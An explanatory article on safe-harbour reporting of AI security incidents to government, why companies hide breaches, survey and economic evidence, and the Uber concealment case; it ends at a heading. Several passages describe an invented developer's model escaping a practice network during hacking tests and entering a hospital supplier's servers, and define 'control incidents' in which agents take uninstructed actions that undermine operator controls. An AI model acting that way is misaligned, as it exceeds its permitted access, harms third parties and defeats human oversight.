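# Safe-harbour reporting of AI security incidents to government, and why companies hide breaches

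## What it means to report a breach to government, and what a safe harbour protects

In safe-harbour reporting, a company tells a public authority about a security incident and receives a legal or official assurance that, if it meets stated conditions, it will be protected from some or all penalties or from some legal uses of the report. A security incident is an event that compromises a computer system or the information in it, and a breach is an incident in which someone gains access without permission. Companies often keep breaches quiet because a report can lead to fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The authorities then cannot warn whoever the intruder attacks next. Governments offer safe harbours to encourage companies to report.

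Such promises exist outside AI. The US aviation regulator waives penalties for some people who report their own errors, US law protects companies that share data about cyber threats, and an Australian law limits how agencies may use a company's account of a breach. The question became pressing in 2026 for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, after some of their models broke into other organisations' computers.

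### Who hears about a breach

Reporting a breach to government means telling a public authority, which may keep the matter confidential. Police and cybersecurity agencies can use the report to trace the intruder, warn other targets and help with repairs. Regulators can investigate whether the company took reasonable care and fine it if it did not. A company can report to government without notifying any customers, though the people affected need the news to protect themselves, for example by changing passwords or freezing their credit. Investors, journalists and competitors use news of a breach to judge the company.

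US Securities and Exchange Commission rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, according to a September 2026 CNA explainer. Duties to notify individuals come mainly from state law. No federal law broadly requires AI developers to make public dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

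California passed the first state law on breach notification in 2002 and Alabama the last in 2018, according to IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists. Legislators wrote these laws mainly to alert people to identity theft, so the laws cover personal data, defined fairly narrowly. Krasnow's *State Breach Notification Laws* (2018) gives the basic definition as a person's name together with something like a Social Security or driver's licence number. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), a survey of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, counts 24 jurisdictions that also cover medical information and 22 that also cover biometric identifiers. A law may also include a test of harm. In Alabama, a company must notify residents if the company itself determines that an unauthorised person has acquired their information and that substantial harm is reasonably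 likely, according to Perkins Coie's *Security Breach Notification Law Chart* (2025).

These limits leave a large gap for AI companies. A company's model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, are among the most valuable things a thief could take, because anyone who copies the file has the model. But the theft of that file alone would not trigger a typical state notice, because it contains no list of names and Social Security numbers.

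State laws can also make a company's report to government public. In the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse survey, 36 jurisdictions require a report to the attorney general or another state agency, and 21 publish that information in searchable online portals. Individuals can sue over violations of the notification rules in 24 jurisdictions. A company's lawyers will consider both the publicity and the risk of lawsuits before the company reports a breach to a state.

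There is some evidence that mandatory reporting still helps. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite work by Kesari, who found that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because it deterred careless practices. Kesari also found that where state laws exempted encrypted data, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key.

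### The company as victim and the company as source of harm

An AI company can be the victim of a breach or the source of the harm. It is the victim in an intrusion into a developer, when someone breaks into its systems. For example, a thief might buy an employee's password at Northlake, an invented AI developer, then enter the company's servers and copy the weights of its newest model. The company is the source of the harm in an intrusion by a model, when its own model enters another organisation's system without permission. While Northlake is testing the model's hacking skills on a practice network, for instance, the model might find an open connection to the internet and get into the servers of a hospital supplier, which would then be the victim.

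Northlake would have reasons to stay silent in both cases. After the theft, it would fear looking careless to customers and investors. After the break-in at the supplier, it would also have to worry about the supplier's lawyers and perhaps prosecutors. CNA explains that the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and cybercrime statutes to argue that the developer recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the White House task force on AI, said in October 2026 of developers whose products hack others, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Silence would also do a different kind of damage after the break-in, because the supplier may not know that anyone has been in its servers, and Northlake may be the only party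 able to tell it.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Security Agency drew a similar distinction in voluntary guidance of October 2026, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A cybersecurity incident targets information or a computer system, whereas the source of a "control incident" is the AI system itself. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the controls its operator set up to limit the task or preserve human oversight. These actions count even if nobody outside the developer notices any effect, so the category is much broader than intrusions by a model. It excludes cases where an adversary directs the agent, for instance through instructions planted in text that the agent reads.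 Northlake's failed test would be a control incident at Northlake and a cybersecurity incident at the supplier, so both companies might have something to report.

The agencies also opened channels for near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not. In other fields, near misses are far more common than accidents, so they offer many lessons. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use a separate category, the critical safety incident, for the events that frontier developers must report. Each state sets its own threshold for which developers it covers.

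The agencies' full term is "super intelligence control incident". In late September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", and most federal documents since then have done so. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI. In a federal document, "Super Intelligence" therefore means AI of any kind, including systems far short of human ability.

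### The parts of a safe harbour

A thorough incident report is risky for a company to write. It may set out exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same facts. Lawmakers and agencies can lower this risk in several ways, and they can combine these methods.

"Safe harbour" also has another meaning in AI. In January 2026, the security platform HackerOne launched a framework under which companies promise not to take legal action against outside researchers who test their AI systems in good faith (Help Net Security, *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, 2026). This framework does not protect companies that report to government.

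The simplest protection is confidentiality. The authority undertakes not to publish the report, and the law exempts it from the freedom-of-information requests that journalists or competitors could otherwise use to seek it. This eases the fear that the report will bring bad publicity or reveal an unrepaired weakness to the next attacker. The authority can still act on what it has read, and a court can still order the company to produce its own records. Secrecy also does harm, and how much depends on the kind of incident. Wei and Heim observe that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, whereas sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning. If Northlake's model escaped its practice network through a common mistake in test design, other developers should hear about it.

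A use limitation goes further by restricting what the authority may do with the report. Typically the agency may use it to warn others or help with the response, but not to penalise the company that sent it. This addresses the company's fear that its own report will be used as evidence against it. The company can still face a case over the breach if an investigator learns the same facts from a whistleblower or the company's own logs. Much depends on the drafting, above all on whether investigators may use the report as a lead to find the same evidence elsewhere.

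A liability shield prevents lawsuits over sharing information with government. The logs a company hands over may contain customers' messages or a partner's trade secrets, and its lawyers may worry that sharing them breaks a privacy law or a contract. The shield doesn't cover the breach itself, so the hospital supplier would keep every claim it had against Northlake for the damage to its servers.

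A safe harbour can also preserve legal privilege, which lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. After a breach, the lawyers often commission the technical investigation, partly so that privilege will cover its findings. Giving those findings to an outsider, even a government agency, can forfeit the protection, and plaintiffs may then demand them too. A rule that preserves privilege lets the company share the findings with the agency without losing that protection. Privilege never covered the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can still seek them in discovery, including by questioning engineers under oath about what they saw.

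The US Justice Department openly offers reduced penalties, which ease the fear of a ruinous punishment. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026) describes a March 2026 policy under which the Department will decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and promptly fixes the cause, provided there are no aggravating circumstances such as a repeat offence within five years. A company that cooperates but narrowly misses the conditions may get 50% to 75% off the low end of the federal sentencing range. Other companies can get at most 50% off. A company that escapes prosecution must still pay restitution and give up its gains where appropriate. The policy deals with a company's own crimes, so it offers little to one that is purely the victim of a theft and matters more to one whose model broke into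 someone else's systems or whose managers covered up a breach.

Some lawyers doubt the value of this offer. *Recalibrating The Disclosure Decision*, from the law firm Steptoe, stresses that leniency remains discretionary, that internal investigations regularly cost millions of dollars, and that a company must also weigh the chance that the government would have found out anyway. Mondaq's *Let's Make A Deal* (2026) questions whether companies can trust the present Department to follow its own policy, given its treatment of the president's political opponents. To show good faith, the Department declined to prosecute the French device maker Balt almost as soon as the policy was out. But that was a foreign-bribery case, so it is weak evidence of how prosecutors would treat a developer after a break-in.

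Full immunity protects a company from any penalty by the authority that grants it, but other authorities and private plaintiffs can still act, and customers can still leave. Because immunity covers negligent companies as well as unlucky ones, a government might attach exceptions, as the United States does in aviation.

Unlike the other protections, practical help leaves a company's legal risks unchanged. It addresses the objection that reporting takes up staff time during a crisis and brings nothing in return. A related example is Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse run by CISA, the Treasury and the Department of War. It checks software flaws that AI tools have found and speeds validated information to the vendors and operators who must patch them, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Gold Eagle handles flaws rather than breaches, but an agency could offer a company under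 attack similar help in return for a report.

### Agencies that help and agencies that punish

A promise may bind only the agency that makes it, and governments tend to have different agencies help breached companies and punish them. In the United States, CISA mainly helps victims and circulates warnings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursues companies for unfair or deceptive practices, which can include concealing a known security weakness. State attorneys general enforce state laws. The FBI pursues the intruders on the victim's behalf, but it is part of the Justice Department, which also prosecutes companies.

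There are good reasons for the separation. Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that agencies without regulatory powers generally run non-punitive systems designed for learning, and that companies may trust these agencies more because they cannot punish anyone. Regulators usually run the compulsory systems, which are meant to hold companies accountable. Few systems achieve both aims, since learning requires companies to be candid and the risk of a fine discourages that. Wei and Heim studied harms caused by AI systems and excluded attacks on them, so their findings apply more directly to intrusions by a model than to thefts from a developer.

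This separation can expose a company that reports. Suppose Northlake reports the theft of its weights to CISA in confidence. Unless a statute forbids it, the FTC can still open an inquiry and demand the same facts from Northlake directly, and a state attorney general need not honour a federal agency's policy. The Justice Department's offer has a similar gap. National Law Review notes that telling only a regulator generally does not count as self-disclosure, although it may earn limited credit. A company that reports promptly to the wrong office could therefore lose its claim to a declination.

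The White House task force, formally the Super Intelligence Force, faced this problem in November 2026. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says task force officials urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* instead describes the beneficiaries as companies whose defences AI-driven attacks had overwhelmed. The difference matters greatly for Northlake, which might qualify under either account after the theft but could hardly claim to have been overwhelmed when its own model carried out the attack. Under both accounts, the task force could only make a request, which doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.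 The FTC's chairman is a member and attended the meeting, but each agency decides for itself whether to limit liability.

The task force has closer ties to agencies that enforce the law than to those that offer help. CISA is not a member, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without it. The Justice Department has its own task force, which includes the FBI and organises the Department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that it is also the Department's principal contact with the White House group. A report to the White House group could therefore reach prosecutors unless a rule prevents it, and only Congress could make a rule that binds every federal agency and the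 states.

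## How many breaches go unreported, and why silence can pay

Nobody knows how many breaches companies hide, because a breach that stays hidden leaves no public record. Researchers have instead surveyed security staff, compared criminals' lists of victims with public announcements, and studied hidden attacks that later came to light. In one survey only 3% of victims had failed to report, while in others about half had stayed silent or felt pressure to. The results differ partly because "unreported" can mean that a company kept the news from the government, from its investors or even from its own directors.

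### Surveys of security staff

In 2023 the security company Bitdefender surveyed about 400 IT and security professionals in the United States and five European countries, all at companies with at least 1,000 employees. Nearly 30% admitted keeping a breach quiet, according to Burnside's *Why Are IT Professionals Keeping Quiet About Data Breaches?* (2023), and 42% said they had been told to. The share who said they had been told to keep quiet rose to 57.6% in 2025 and was 55.2% in 2026, as Sussman reports in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (2026), on Bitdefender's own site.

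The rise may be smaller than it looks. Bitdefender surveyed 1,200 people in 2026, but the 55.2% is a share of only the roughly half who had experienced a breach or other incident in the past year. That is about 28% of everyone surveyed. Sussman gives the 2023 figure simply as a share of respondents, so the two numbers may not be comparable. The mix of countries also changed, with Singapore replacing Spain. And even when an engineer was told to keep quiet, the company's lawyers may have told the authorities in confidence.

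Keeper Security, which also sells security products, asked more directly about reporting. Among IT and security leaders who had experienced an incident, 48% said they had not reported it to the appropriate authorities, and 41% of incidents had not even reached the company's own leadership, according to Maddison, in *Many firms aren't reporting breaches to the proper authorities*. The most common reasons were fear of repercussions (43%) and financial harm (40%), but 36% had thought a report unnecessary and 32% had forgotten. Maddison gives no sample size and doesn't say how serious the incidents were, so some may not have needed reporting.

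Security vendors have a commercial interest in alarming numbers. Lydon (2022), in *Corporate under-reporting of cybercrime*, a master's thesis at Royal Holloway, University of London, declines to base its analysis on vendors' statistics for that reason and because they define their terms inconsistently. Official figures are also hard to compare with businesses' own. UK crime-counting rules, for example, do not treat a phishing email that leads to a hack as a separate crime, so police and business figures count different things. Lydon instead interviewed 12 experienced security professionals anonymously, and they said that most companies do not report cybercrime to the police. Twelve interviews are too few to estimate a reporting rate, but the interviewees had little reason to exaggerate, and several worked for firms that see many companies' incidents.

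The UK government's survey has a much better sample. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) selects businesses at random and weights the answers to represent the whole country. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025 technical report* gives a sample of 2,180 businesses, and its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes the same method. In the 2025/2026 results, only 40% of businesses had reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the company, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, though 81% had informed their directors or trustees after a breach. Keeper's respondents may therefore have been unusually secretive inside their own companies, or Keeper may have asked about smaller incidents.

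For 69% of the affected businesses, the most disruptive incident was phishing, according to Trowers & Hamlins' *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2026* (2026), and a company may reasonably see no point in telling anyone about a fraudulent email. The 40% therefore doesn't mean that six businesses in ten covered up a serious intrusion. The law firm also notes that the survey only covers incidents that businesses noticed and were willing to admit. Small companies may notice fewer of them. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026*, 69% of large businesses had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of those in the smallest category.

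The strongest contrary evidence also comes from a vendor. Sophos commissioned a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 14 countries in early 2024. Of these, 2,974 worked for organisations that had suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals typically encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. According to Adam's *The role of law enforcement in remediating ransomware attacks*, 97% of this group said they had reported the attack to the police or another official body. The lowest rate for any country was 90%, in Australia, and the lowest for any industry was 85%, in distribution and transport.

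These results are less contradictory than they seem. Ransomware can stop a company from working, which makes it hard to hide, and the Sophos survey included hospitals and government bodies that often have a legal duty to report. A thief who quietly copies a file causes no such disruption. The theft of an AI company's model weights would be closer to this second case, so the 97% figure is weak evidence that a company would report it.

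### Counting from criminals' leak sites

Researchers also estimate concealment from ransomware gangs' own lists of victims. Many gangs copy a victim's data before they encrypt it, then threaten to publish the copy if the victim doesn't pay. They name the companies that refuse on a "leak site", usually on the dark web. For each name, researchers look for a matching press release, stock-exchange filing or entry in a state's breach database. If they find none, they count the breach as unreported.

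The method can undercount or overcount unreported breaches. Victims who pay quickly may never appear on the site, although they have the most to hide. Researchers can't see confidential reports to the police, so companies that reported this way appear to have stayed silent. Gangs also have reasons to lie, and may list an old theft again, exaggerate a trivial one or name a well-known customer of the company they actually attacked.

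Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies, and 40 of them pay and stay off its leak site. Of the 60 on the site, 20 announce the attack publicly, 25 tell only the police and 15 tell nobody. A researcher who compared the site with public announcements would count 40 unreported attacks. If 30 of the companies that paid also told nobody, the true number would be 45. The researcher's total would be close, but it would include only 15 of those 45 companies and would wrongly include the 25 that told the police. Even an accurate total from a leak site would therefore be a poor guide to which companies hide breaches and why.

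### What hidden attacks did to share prices

In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the accountancy researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne used share prices to look for evidence that companies conceal attacks. Earlier researchers had found that cyber-attacks barely moved share prices, but they had relied almost entirely on attacks that companies chose to disclose. Amir, Levi and Livne compared disclosed attacks with ones that companies had hidden and outsiders had later revealed.

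Their sample had 276 attacks on 156 US public companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed 143 as disclosed and 47 as withheld, meaning an outsider broke the news after the company had known about the attack for at least two days. In the other 86, the company said the attack was immaterial after it became public, or didn't respond to the reports. For each attack, the researchers measured how far the share price fell relative to the market.

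Share prices fell by an average of 0.3% over about three days and 0.72% over a month when companies disclosed an attack promptly, compared with 1.5% and 3.56% when outsiders revealed an attack the company had hidden. For a company worth $10 billion, the one-month falls would be $72 million and $356 million. The researchers concluded that companies disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones.

The larger falls could also be a punishment for concealment, because investors who catch managers hiding one problem may suspect others. The researchers tested this with 38 companies that had published estimates of the damage. For attacks of similar cost, companies that had withheld the news lost about 2.3% more in the first few days, though with so few cases this could be chance. Independent measures of severity give weak evidence that the hidden attacks were worse. On a ten-point scale, they averaged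 4.9, compared with 4.3 for disclosed attacks. Both explanations are probably partly right. However, the sample can only include hidden attacks that came out. If large attacks are harder to keep secret, the ones still hidden may be milder.

The researchers also estimated how suspicious investors must be before managers disclose an attack. In their model, investors know that some silent companies are hiding attacks, so they mark down every silent company. The markdown equals the chance that a company is hiding an attack multiplied by the average damage from hidden attacks. A manager gains by disclosing only if the actual damage is smaller than this markdown. The researchers took 3.56% as the average hidden damage. They assumed that disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would admit, which made the largest 1.44%, twice the average of 0.72%. By this estimate,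 managers disclose once investors think there is at least a 40% chance (1.44 divided by 3.56) that an attack has occurred. Without the assumption of an even spread, the minimum would be 20%.

Companies that hid attacks had fewer stock analysts following them (an average of 9.9, against 14.1 for those that disclosed) and more reported weaknesses in their financial controls. It makes sense that companies under less scrutiny hide more. The researchers think litigation is probably the real reason companies stay silent, since lawsuits follow almost every disclosure. Yet high-technology companies, which they treat as more exposed to lawsuits, were more likely to disclose. This may be because a company at high risk of being sued also faces a worse lawsuit if its concealment comes out. Technology companies may also be better at finding and fixing breaches.

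Managers can also have a personal reason to delay. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that had withheld news of an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on the news when state law clearly required a report than when disclosure was largely up to them.

All of this concerns disclosure to investors. A confidential report to government need not affect the share price, which is one reason companies might accept it more readily, if they believe it will stay confidential.

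### Lawyers and the missing report

A company that reports a breach to the authorities may still have little in writing to give them, often because its lawyers want to preserve legal privilege over the investigation. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others to learn how this concern with privilege affects the response to a breach.

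None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half told them not to as standard practice. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in under 5% of cases. Several lawyers attributed the move away from reports to court decisions involving the bank Capital One in 2020 and the convenience-store chain Rutter's in 2021, which made them doubt that privilege would protect such reports. One lawyer had commissioned reports in about three-quarters of cases before the Capital One decision, but in no more than about a quarter afterwards.

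When there is a report, lawyers typically help write it. One lawyer tells investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". Many are especially wary of recommendations, because if investigators propose nine improvements and the company makes only three, a plaintiff could point to the other six after the next breach. Lawyers are also more willing to commission a report when the company had good security and was unlucky. Several said they would avoid one when the findings were very bad, so the breaches that others could learn the most from tend to be the least documented.

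Lawyers' willingness to cooperate depends on the agency. Most would brief law enforcement orally, and several said the FBI understood the risk to privilege and accepted spoken updates. One always complied with requests from the Securities and Exchange Commission because his clients depended on a good relationship with it. Many saw little point in cooperating with the Federal Trade Commission, which they thought was either too short of staff to act or determined to punish companies whether or not they cooperated. One lawyer said the FTC often asks for anything a company has given to another government body. That makes it riskier to help the FBI, and a regulator confirmed that many lawyers assume information given to one agency will reach them all.

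Schwarcz and colleagues warn that interviews cannot measure exactly how common these practices are. They also did not interview companies' in-house lawyers. But they did speak to lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers, so they reached a large part of this specialised business.

They also suspect that lawyers overstate the danger. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, and many suits end before the company must hand over documents. Some law firms handle thousands of breaches a year through a standard process, and the emphasis on privilege helps keep lawyers in charge. A company deciding whether to report may therefore overestimate the legal cost because it relies on an adviser who benefits from caution.

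### The company's choice

A simple formula can bring these pressures together. Let R be the extra cost of reporting, including legal work, penalties, lawsuits and lost customers. Let A be the value of any help the company gets in return. Let p be the chance that a hidden breach comes out anyway, and H the cost to the company if it does. A company that cares only about its expected costs reports when

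R − A < p × H.

Repairs that cost the same either way don't affect the choice, so they stay out of the formula.

Northlake, the invented AI developer, has had its weights stolen. Reporting the theft would cost it $10 million and bring no help. If it stays silent, it sees a 20% chance that the theft will come out, in which case it would lose $30 million. The table shows this choice, in millions of dollars, and how two policies would change it.

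| Situation | R − A | p × H | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection or help | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | Hide |
| Protection cuts R to 7, and help is worth 2 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | Report |
| No protection or help, but p rises to 0.4 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0.4 × 30 = 12 | Report |

In this example, the safe harbour leads Northlake to report only when combined with the help. Protection alone would leave the cost of reporting at $7 million and help alone at $8 million, both above the $6 million expected cost of hiding. Better detection would lead Northlake to report even without protection or help, once p exceeds one in three.

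Some evidence suggests that help matters. In the Sophos survey, 61% of victims received advice from officials and 60% got help with the investigation. Among those whose data the criminals had encrypted, 58% got help recovering it. Adam also lists the reasons given by the 86 victims who didn't report. The two most common, at 27% each, were fear of fines, charges or extra work (R in the formula) and the belief that reporting would bring them no benefit (an A of zero).

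The formula also helps explain why companies might hide severe attacks and disclose mild ones. A fixed penalty for concealment is less of a deterrent when the breach is more costly to report. Suppose a company caught hiding a breach pays everything it would have paid for reporting, plus a $20 million penalty. If reporting costs $10 million, H is $30 million, as in Northlake's case. When p is 0.4, the expected cost of hiding is $12 million, so the company reports. If the breach is worse and reporting costs $40 million, H rises to $60 million. At the same risk of discovery, the expected cost of hiding is $24 million, so the company stays silent.

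Attackers can also change the calculation. Sussman describes quieter attacks in which criminals approach only the IT or security team and offer confidentiality as part of the deal. Uber paid the hackers behind its 2016 breach and kept it secret. If a $2 million payment cut Northlake's p from 20% to 5%, hiding would cost it $2 million plus an expected $1.5 million, a total of $3.5 million. That is less than even the $5 million cost of reporting under the safe harbour. But Northlake would be relying on a criminal's promise, and the payment would make any later exposure look worse. Attackers also threaten to tell regulators about companies that refuse to pay.

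Some breaches go unreported without anyone comparing R with p × H. Some people in Keeper's survey forgot to report, and leaders who never hear of a breach cannot decide what to do about it. Companies may also decide that an incident doesn't merit a report, as OpenAI did after a breach in 2023. A safe harbour does little in these cases. Clear internal rules and legal definitions would probably help more.

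### Forcing companies to report

A government could make reporting compulsory instead of persuading companies to report. Stefan Laube and Rainer Böhme modelled what would happen, prompted by a proposed European Union directive. They published an early version of *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* in 2015 and a journal version in 2016.

The model has two identical companies, which stand for a whole economy. Each chooses how much to spend on security, and more spending makes a breach less likely, with diminishing returns. A breach at one company can spread to the other. In the main example, a company's systems miss 20% of its breaches. When a company detects a breach, it decides whether to tell the authority, which can use the report to advise the other company and reduce the chance that attacks spread. The reporting company bears a disclosure cost, from bureaucracy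 and possible bad publicity, while the other company gets the protection.

The government then audits companies at random and fines those with an unreported breach. A company that reports pays the disclosure cost for certain. A company that hides pays only if an audit catches it, but then it pays the disclosure cost and the fine. It therefore reports when the chance of an audit is at least

disclosure cost ÷ (disclosure cost + fine).

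This is the earlier formula for the case where the authority gives no help and only an audit can reveal a breach. If disclosure costs Northlake $10 million and the fine is $20 million, the government must audit one company in three. Without audits, no fine is large enough to make companies report, because they would never have to pay it.

If the fine for hiding a breach only equals the cost of disclosing it, the government must audit half of all companies. Laube and Böhme calculate that this would mean 40,000 audits per period in Germany, which had 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012. A larger fine would reduce the number of audits needed, but it would also penalise companies more heavily for breaches they never noticed, because an auditor cannot tell whether an unreported breach was hidden or missed. Heavy enforcement can also lead companies to spend more on security than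 it is worth.

Laube and Böhme conclude that compulsory reporting lowers total costs only when breaches spread easily between companies, disclosure is cheap, companies are good at detecting breaches and the authority makes good use of what it learns. Even with optimistic assumptions about the authority, they find that it is hard to set a fine that leaves society better off.

Some of this pessimism comes from the model's assumptions. It counts fines as a cost to society, although the government receives the money, and it leaves out the customers whom a report might protect. It also leaves out the other ways breaches become public. Target confirmed its 2013 breach after customers and card companies had revealed it, and LinkedIn acknowledged the theft of 6.5 million passwords after the hackers posted them online. Each such route reduces the need for audits. But the model also assumes that audits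 are free to the government and find every breach, which makes enforcement look easier than it is. Kesari's finding that reports to state attorneys general reduced identity theft also provides some real-world evidence for compulsory reporting.

In Laube and Böhme's model, the necessary audit rate falls as disclosure gets cheaper, so safe harbours could also be useful inside a compulsory system. If protection and help cut Northlake's cost of reporting to $5 million, while a company caught hiding a breach still loses $30 million, the government needs to audit one company in six instead of one in three. It would also have less reason to raise the fine, which falls even on companies that failed to notice a breach.

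### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out what other companies gain from a report. Suppose Northlake's report would let other developers block the same intruder and save $8 million between them. With no safe harbour, reporting costs Northlake $4 million more than hiding, so it stays silent, even though the others would gain twice that. This gap is the main economic case for government involvement. It also explains why officials might offer generous terms to a company that doesn't obviously deserve them.

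Disclosing a breach can help others a great deal. In 2020 intruders exploited SolarWinds software to get into many private companies and US government systems. The attack went unnoticed for months until the security firm FireEye found it in its own network, announced it and shared the technical traces that others could look for. Lydon quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told Congress that the hearing on the attack was taking place only because FireEye had been open. FireEye sells security expertise, though, so disclosing the breach may have helped its reputation more than it would help most companies.

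The formula also takes the breach as given, but a safe harbour might affect how hard companies try to prevent one. Economists use the term moral hazard for people's tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the cost. Without the safe harbour, Northlake would hide a theft, at an expected cost of $6 million. The safe harbour would lead it to report the theft instead, which would reduce the cost to $5 million. Suppose a $550,000 security measure would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 20% to 10%. The measure would save Northlake an average of $600,000 a year without the safe harbour but only $500,000 with it, so Northlake would no longer buy it.

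The effect depends on who suffers the damage. If each theft also cost Northlake $20 million in repairs and lost business that no safe harbour covers, the measure would save at least $2.5 million a year in either case, so Northlake would still buy it. A company that is breached usually has losses like these. When a company's own model breaks into somebody else's systems, most of the direct damage falls on the other organisation, so the developer's incentive to be careful depends more on the threat of penalties and lawsuits. Moral hazard is therefore a stronger objection to protecting developers when their model breaks into another organisation than when they are breached themselves.

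Compulsory reporting can also distort security spending. *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) found, in a companion model, that companies required to share information spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose giving the response to a breach its own privilege, which a company would keep even if it shared its findings. In return, to limit moral hazard, the company would have to disclose a standard set of technical facts that regulators and plaintiffs could use against it. The privilege would not cover security work done before a breach. Almost everyone they interviewed said that worries about confidentiality had little effect on that work, so protecting it would make careless companies harder to hold to account without making anyone safer.

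## Two companies that paid: Uber and Colonial Pipeline

Uber and Colonial Pipeline both paid criminals after a breach. Uber, the ride-hailing company, kept its 2016 breach from the government for more than a year. Colonial, whose pipeline carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast, called the FBI within hours of an attack in 2021.

| | Uber | Colonial Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the attack | October 2016 | May 2021 |
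| What the attackers did | Copied data on about 57 million people | Copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data and encrypted business computers |
| Payment | $100,000 | About 75 bitcoin, worth $4.4 million |
| What the company wanted in return | Silence and deletion of the data | A key to unlock its computers |
| When the government heard | After more than a year | The same day |

### Uber's bug-bounty payment

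In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's cloud storage in code posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used the key to download sensitive information about tens of thousands of drivers. When the breach became public, the FTC began to investigate Uber's security and what the company had said about it, according to *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in the later criminal case.

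Uber hired Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer in 2015. He gave FTC staff a presentation on the company's security, testified to the agency about encryption and other subjects, and supervised at least two of Uber's official statements to it.

In October 2016 hackers got into Uber's private GitHub account, found more keys of the same kind and used them to enter the same cloud storage. They downloaded the unencrypted names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Uber had a duty to tell the FTC about the breach, as both sides later accepted in court, but nobody at the company did.

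Instead, Sullivan and colleagues tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's bug-bounty programme, which rewarded outsiders for finding and reporting security flaws, and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded any data. Uber paid them $100,000 for their signatures and a promise to delete the data. They first signed under pseudonyms, then under their real names after Uber had investigated further.

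Sullivan helped draft the agreement and told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed it. He didn't tell Uber's general counsel, but told other employees that he had. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber encrypted the private data in its cloud storage, which the breach had shown to be partly untrue. The Ninth Circuit found that Sullivan and his team knew that news of the breach would "play very badly" given what Uber had already told the agency.

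Uber hired a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, in autumn 2017. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. He also misstated when Uber had paid them, and left out the size of the breach and of the payment. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with more reporting requirements. In 2018 Uber also paid $148 million to settle with the 50 states and the District of Columbia over both its weak security and its failure to notify drivers, so only part of that sum was for hiding the breach.

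Uber's silence also left the hackers free to continue. In 2019 two men pleaded guilty to the Uber hack and to trying to extort Lynda.com, a LinkedIn-owned training site they had contacted in December 2016. If Uber had reported the hack, investigators would have had a chance to identify the men before that attempt, though they might not have done so in time.

In July 2022 Uber admitted that its staff had concealed the breach from the FTC, and the Justice Department signed a non-prosecution agreement with the company. Prosecutors gave the new management's disclosure as one reason, along with Uber's settlements and improvements to its compliance programme. Uber also agreed to help them prosecute Sullivan. The disclosure came a year late but still seems to have helped the company, though not Sullivan, who had hidden the breach.

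### Which acts were criminal

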